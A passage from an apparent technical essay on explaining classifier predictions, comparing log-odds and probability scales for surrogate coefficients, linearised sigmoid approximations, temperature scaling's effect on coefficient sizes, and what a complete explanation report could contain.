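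The gap in the second task is large, but the task was much harder for the logistic model than for the linear one. The longer version of *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) reproduces the questionnaire. In one question, a feature rises by 3.455 and its linear coefficient is 0.058, so a single multiplication gives the answer, 0.2. In the logistic version, the coefficient is 0.301 and the output starts at 0.088. A participant had to guess that the model used a sigmoid, convert 0.088 to log-odds of −2.34, add 1.04, and convert −1.30 back to 0.214, for a change of about 0.13. The instructions allowed a calculator but suggested relying on intuition.

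The study is therefore good evidence against giving people log-odds coefficients without explanation, but weaker evidence against using them in a report that names the scale and converts them for the reader. It also tested complete models with two features, not local surrogates, and its participants were volunteers from one company.

### The linear alternative and its cost

Both papers propose replacing the sigmoid with a straight line clipped at 0 and 1. They call the result a linearised additive model, or LAM:

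p ≈ ½ + (φ0 + φ·z)/5.2, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The divisor, 5.1992 before rounding, gives the line with the smallest squared error against the sigmoid. Dividing each coefficient by 5.2 then gives a change in probability without retraining the model. In the example with two people, the coefficient of 1.61 becomes an increase of 0.31 for both. Their probabilities rise to 0.41 and 0.56, compared with 0.357 and 0.625 under the logistic model, and each stays on the same side of 0.5 as under that model.

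Dervovic and colleagues tested how linearising models affects their accuracy and calibration on 24 credit and bankruptcy datasets. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Linearising lowered the AUC by 0.000, 0.003 and 0.003 for three types of model. Calibration also got slightly worse, by about 0.005 on average and about 0.03 in the worst bin of predictions.

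The AUC depends only on how a model orders cases. Clipping a single logistic layer changes that order only by creating ties at 0 and 1, so any loss in AUC was likely to be small. There could still be many ties, because the line reaches 0 and 1 where the logistic probabilities are about 0.07 and 0.93, and all predictions beyond those points are clipped. On the Lending Club loan data, between 81% and 94% of one linearised model's predictions were exactly 0 or 1.

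This is a serious problem for explaining single predictions, which are often confident. At p = 0.98, the clipped line has already reached 1, so it shows no change in probability when a feature adds 1.5 to the log-odds. Dividing 1.5 by 5.2 gives 0.29, but the true change is 0.015. An analyst explaining one input knows p(x) and can convert the coefficient exactly, so the approximation is of little use. If the reader needs coefficients in units of probability, fitting a linear model to p is more direct.

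### Why log-odds contributions are easier to add

Suppose a surrogate has log-odds of −1 + 3z1 + 2z2. The probability is 0.27 with both features absent and 0.98 with both present. How much of the rise is attributed to each feature depends on which one is added first.

| Order | Probabilities along the way | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1, then 2 | 0.27 → 0.88 → 0.98 | +0.61 | +0.10 | +0.71 |
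| Feature 2, then 1 | 0.27 → 0.73 → 0.98 | +0.25 | +0.46 | +0.71 |

The log-odds contributions are 3 and 2 in either order. In probability, feature 1 looks six times as important as feature 2 in the first row and about half as important in the second. Averaging over the two orders removes the dependence on order and gives Shapley values of 0.43 and 0.28, but each feature's value then depends on the size of the other's effect.

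Effects measured by removing one feature at a time aren't additive either. Starting from 0.98, removing feature 1 lowers the probability by 0.25 and removing feature 2 lowers it by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.71. A reader who sees the first two figures will probably expect removing both to lower it by 0.35.

The advantage of log-odds is guaranteed only for the surrogate. If the black box has interactions on the log-odds scale, the changes in its log-odds also depend on the order in which features are changed, as in the interaction example.

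Some research suggests that people benefit from a scale on which evidence combines simply. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) asked 329 medical and psychology students how likely an infection was after a positive test. One format gave counts of people, such as "8 out of 10 infected individuals". The other gave odds of 10 to 990 and a rule that a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by eight, so one positive test gives 80 to 990 and two give 640 to 990. Multiplying the odds by a factor is equivalent to adding the factor's logarithm to the log-odds.

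| Question | Correct with counts | Correct with odds |
|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 36.2% | 21.6% |
| Two positive tests | 4.9% | 10.6% |

Odds were harder for a single result but easier for combining results, which a reader with several coefficients has to do. Still, nearly nine in ten students got the combined question wrong. They also answered in odds, so they never had to convert to probability, the step to which Schulz and colleagues attribute the lower scores in some earlier studies.

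*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) tested explanations made of log-odds contributions more directly, but it had only 10 participants, and the published results discussed here include no probability version for comparison. Seven participants struggled with the prior class probabilities, which determine where the sum of contributions starts. Seven answered accurately when the explanation came in steps. A surrogate's intercept plays a similar role to the prior, so a report should explain the intercept as well as list the features.

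### Temperature and comparisons between models

Neural networks are often overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides every class score by one positive number T before the softmax. The user chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled data kept out of training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that the corrected probabilities are proportional to p^(1/T). The ratio of two classes is therefore (p_a/p_b)^(1/T), and its logarithm is

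ln(p_a/p_b) / T

As with Platt scaling, every coefficient of a least-squares surrogate changes by the same factor, here 1/T, if the surrogate is pairwise or there are only two classes. (A lasso penalty or a fixed clipping constant breaks the exact proportion.) For a black box with log-odds of 1 + 3z1 + 2z2, T = 2 has these effects:

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 3 and 2 | 1.5 and 1 |
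| Odds ratios | 20.1 and 7.4 | 4.5 and 2.7 |
| Probability with both features | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| Ratio of the coefficients | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The two versions give every input the same label at a cut-off of 0.5 and rank all inputs in the same order. But someone comparing their coefficients might conclude that the first relies twice as heavily on both features. Coefficient sizes are comparable across models only if the models are calibrated in the same way, ideally on the same data. The ratios between one model's coefficients don't have this problem.

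Calibration data can also produce extreme coefficients. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the classifier makes no mistakes on those data, the best-fitting temperature T is zero. As T approaches zero, the coefficients grow without limit. This is more likely with a small calibration set. They suggest keeping T at or above 1, which prevents the correction from making the model more confident.

With three or more classes, raising the temperature T doesn't shrink all one-versus-rest coefficients by the same factor. For example, if the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first class has one-versus-rest log-odds of 0, which dividing by 2 wouldn't change. But setting T = 2 changes the probabilities to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and the first class's log-odds to −0.34. A higher temperature makes the other classes' probabilities more equal, which changes how much each of those classes affects the log-odds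 and can change the order of the features.

Some recalibration methods have a similar effect even with two classes. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) proposes a temperature that depends on how much of the input the explainer has altered. An earlier version, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), uses ten levels of alteration, each with its own temperature. This is meant to make the probabilities more reliable on altered copies, but it divides the copies' log-odds by different numbers, so a black box that was exactly additive in log-odds may no longer be.

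### What to report

The table shows what a complete report could contain for an imaginary loan applicant with a predicted approval probability of 0.90.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output scale | Log-odds (natural logarithm), from probabilities recalibrated with T = 1.4 |
| Classes compared | Approval against refusal |
| Feature coding and baseline | 1 if income is in the applicant's quartile range, 0 if it is in any other; the intercept describes an applicant with every column out of range |
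| Neighbourhood | 5,000 copies from LIME's default sampling, kernel width 2.37 |
| Loss and clipping | Weighted least squares, ridge penalty λ = 1, probabilities clipped at 0.001 and 0.999 |
| Fit on held-out copies | R² of 0.86 and a typical residual of 0.4 log-odds on 1,000 fresh copies |
| Translation at x | Income: +1.5 log-odds; without it, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.67 |

The feature coding needs particular care because changing it can change the explanation even when the classifier stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on the same inputs with and without binning. Binning barely changed the feature rankings, and rerunning LIME on an unchanged input changed its ranking more than binning did. An analyst who compares two codings should therefore also report how much the coefficients vary between runs.

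To get the last row of the table, start from the black box's own log-odds at x, subtract the coefficient and apply the sigmoid:

sigmoid(ℓ(x) − φ_j) = sigmoid(2.197 − 1.5) = 0.67

This is still the surrogate's estimate of the effect. In the interaction example, the same calculation for feature 1 gives 0.91, while the black box returns 0.95 when that feature is removed. If the feature is a word or an image region, the analyst can get the actual value by querying the black box once more with the feature removed. For a range feature, "removed" covers many possible values, so the analyst has to query several of them and report the average or the spread.
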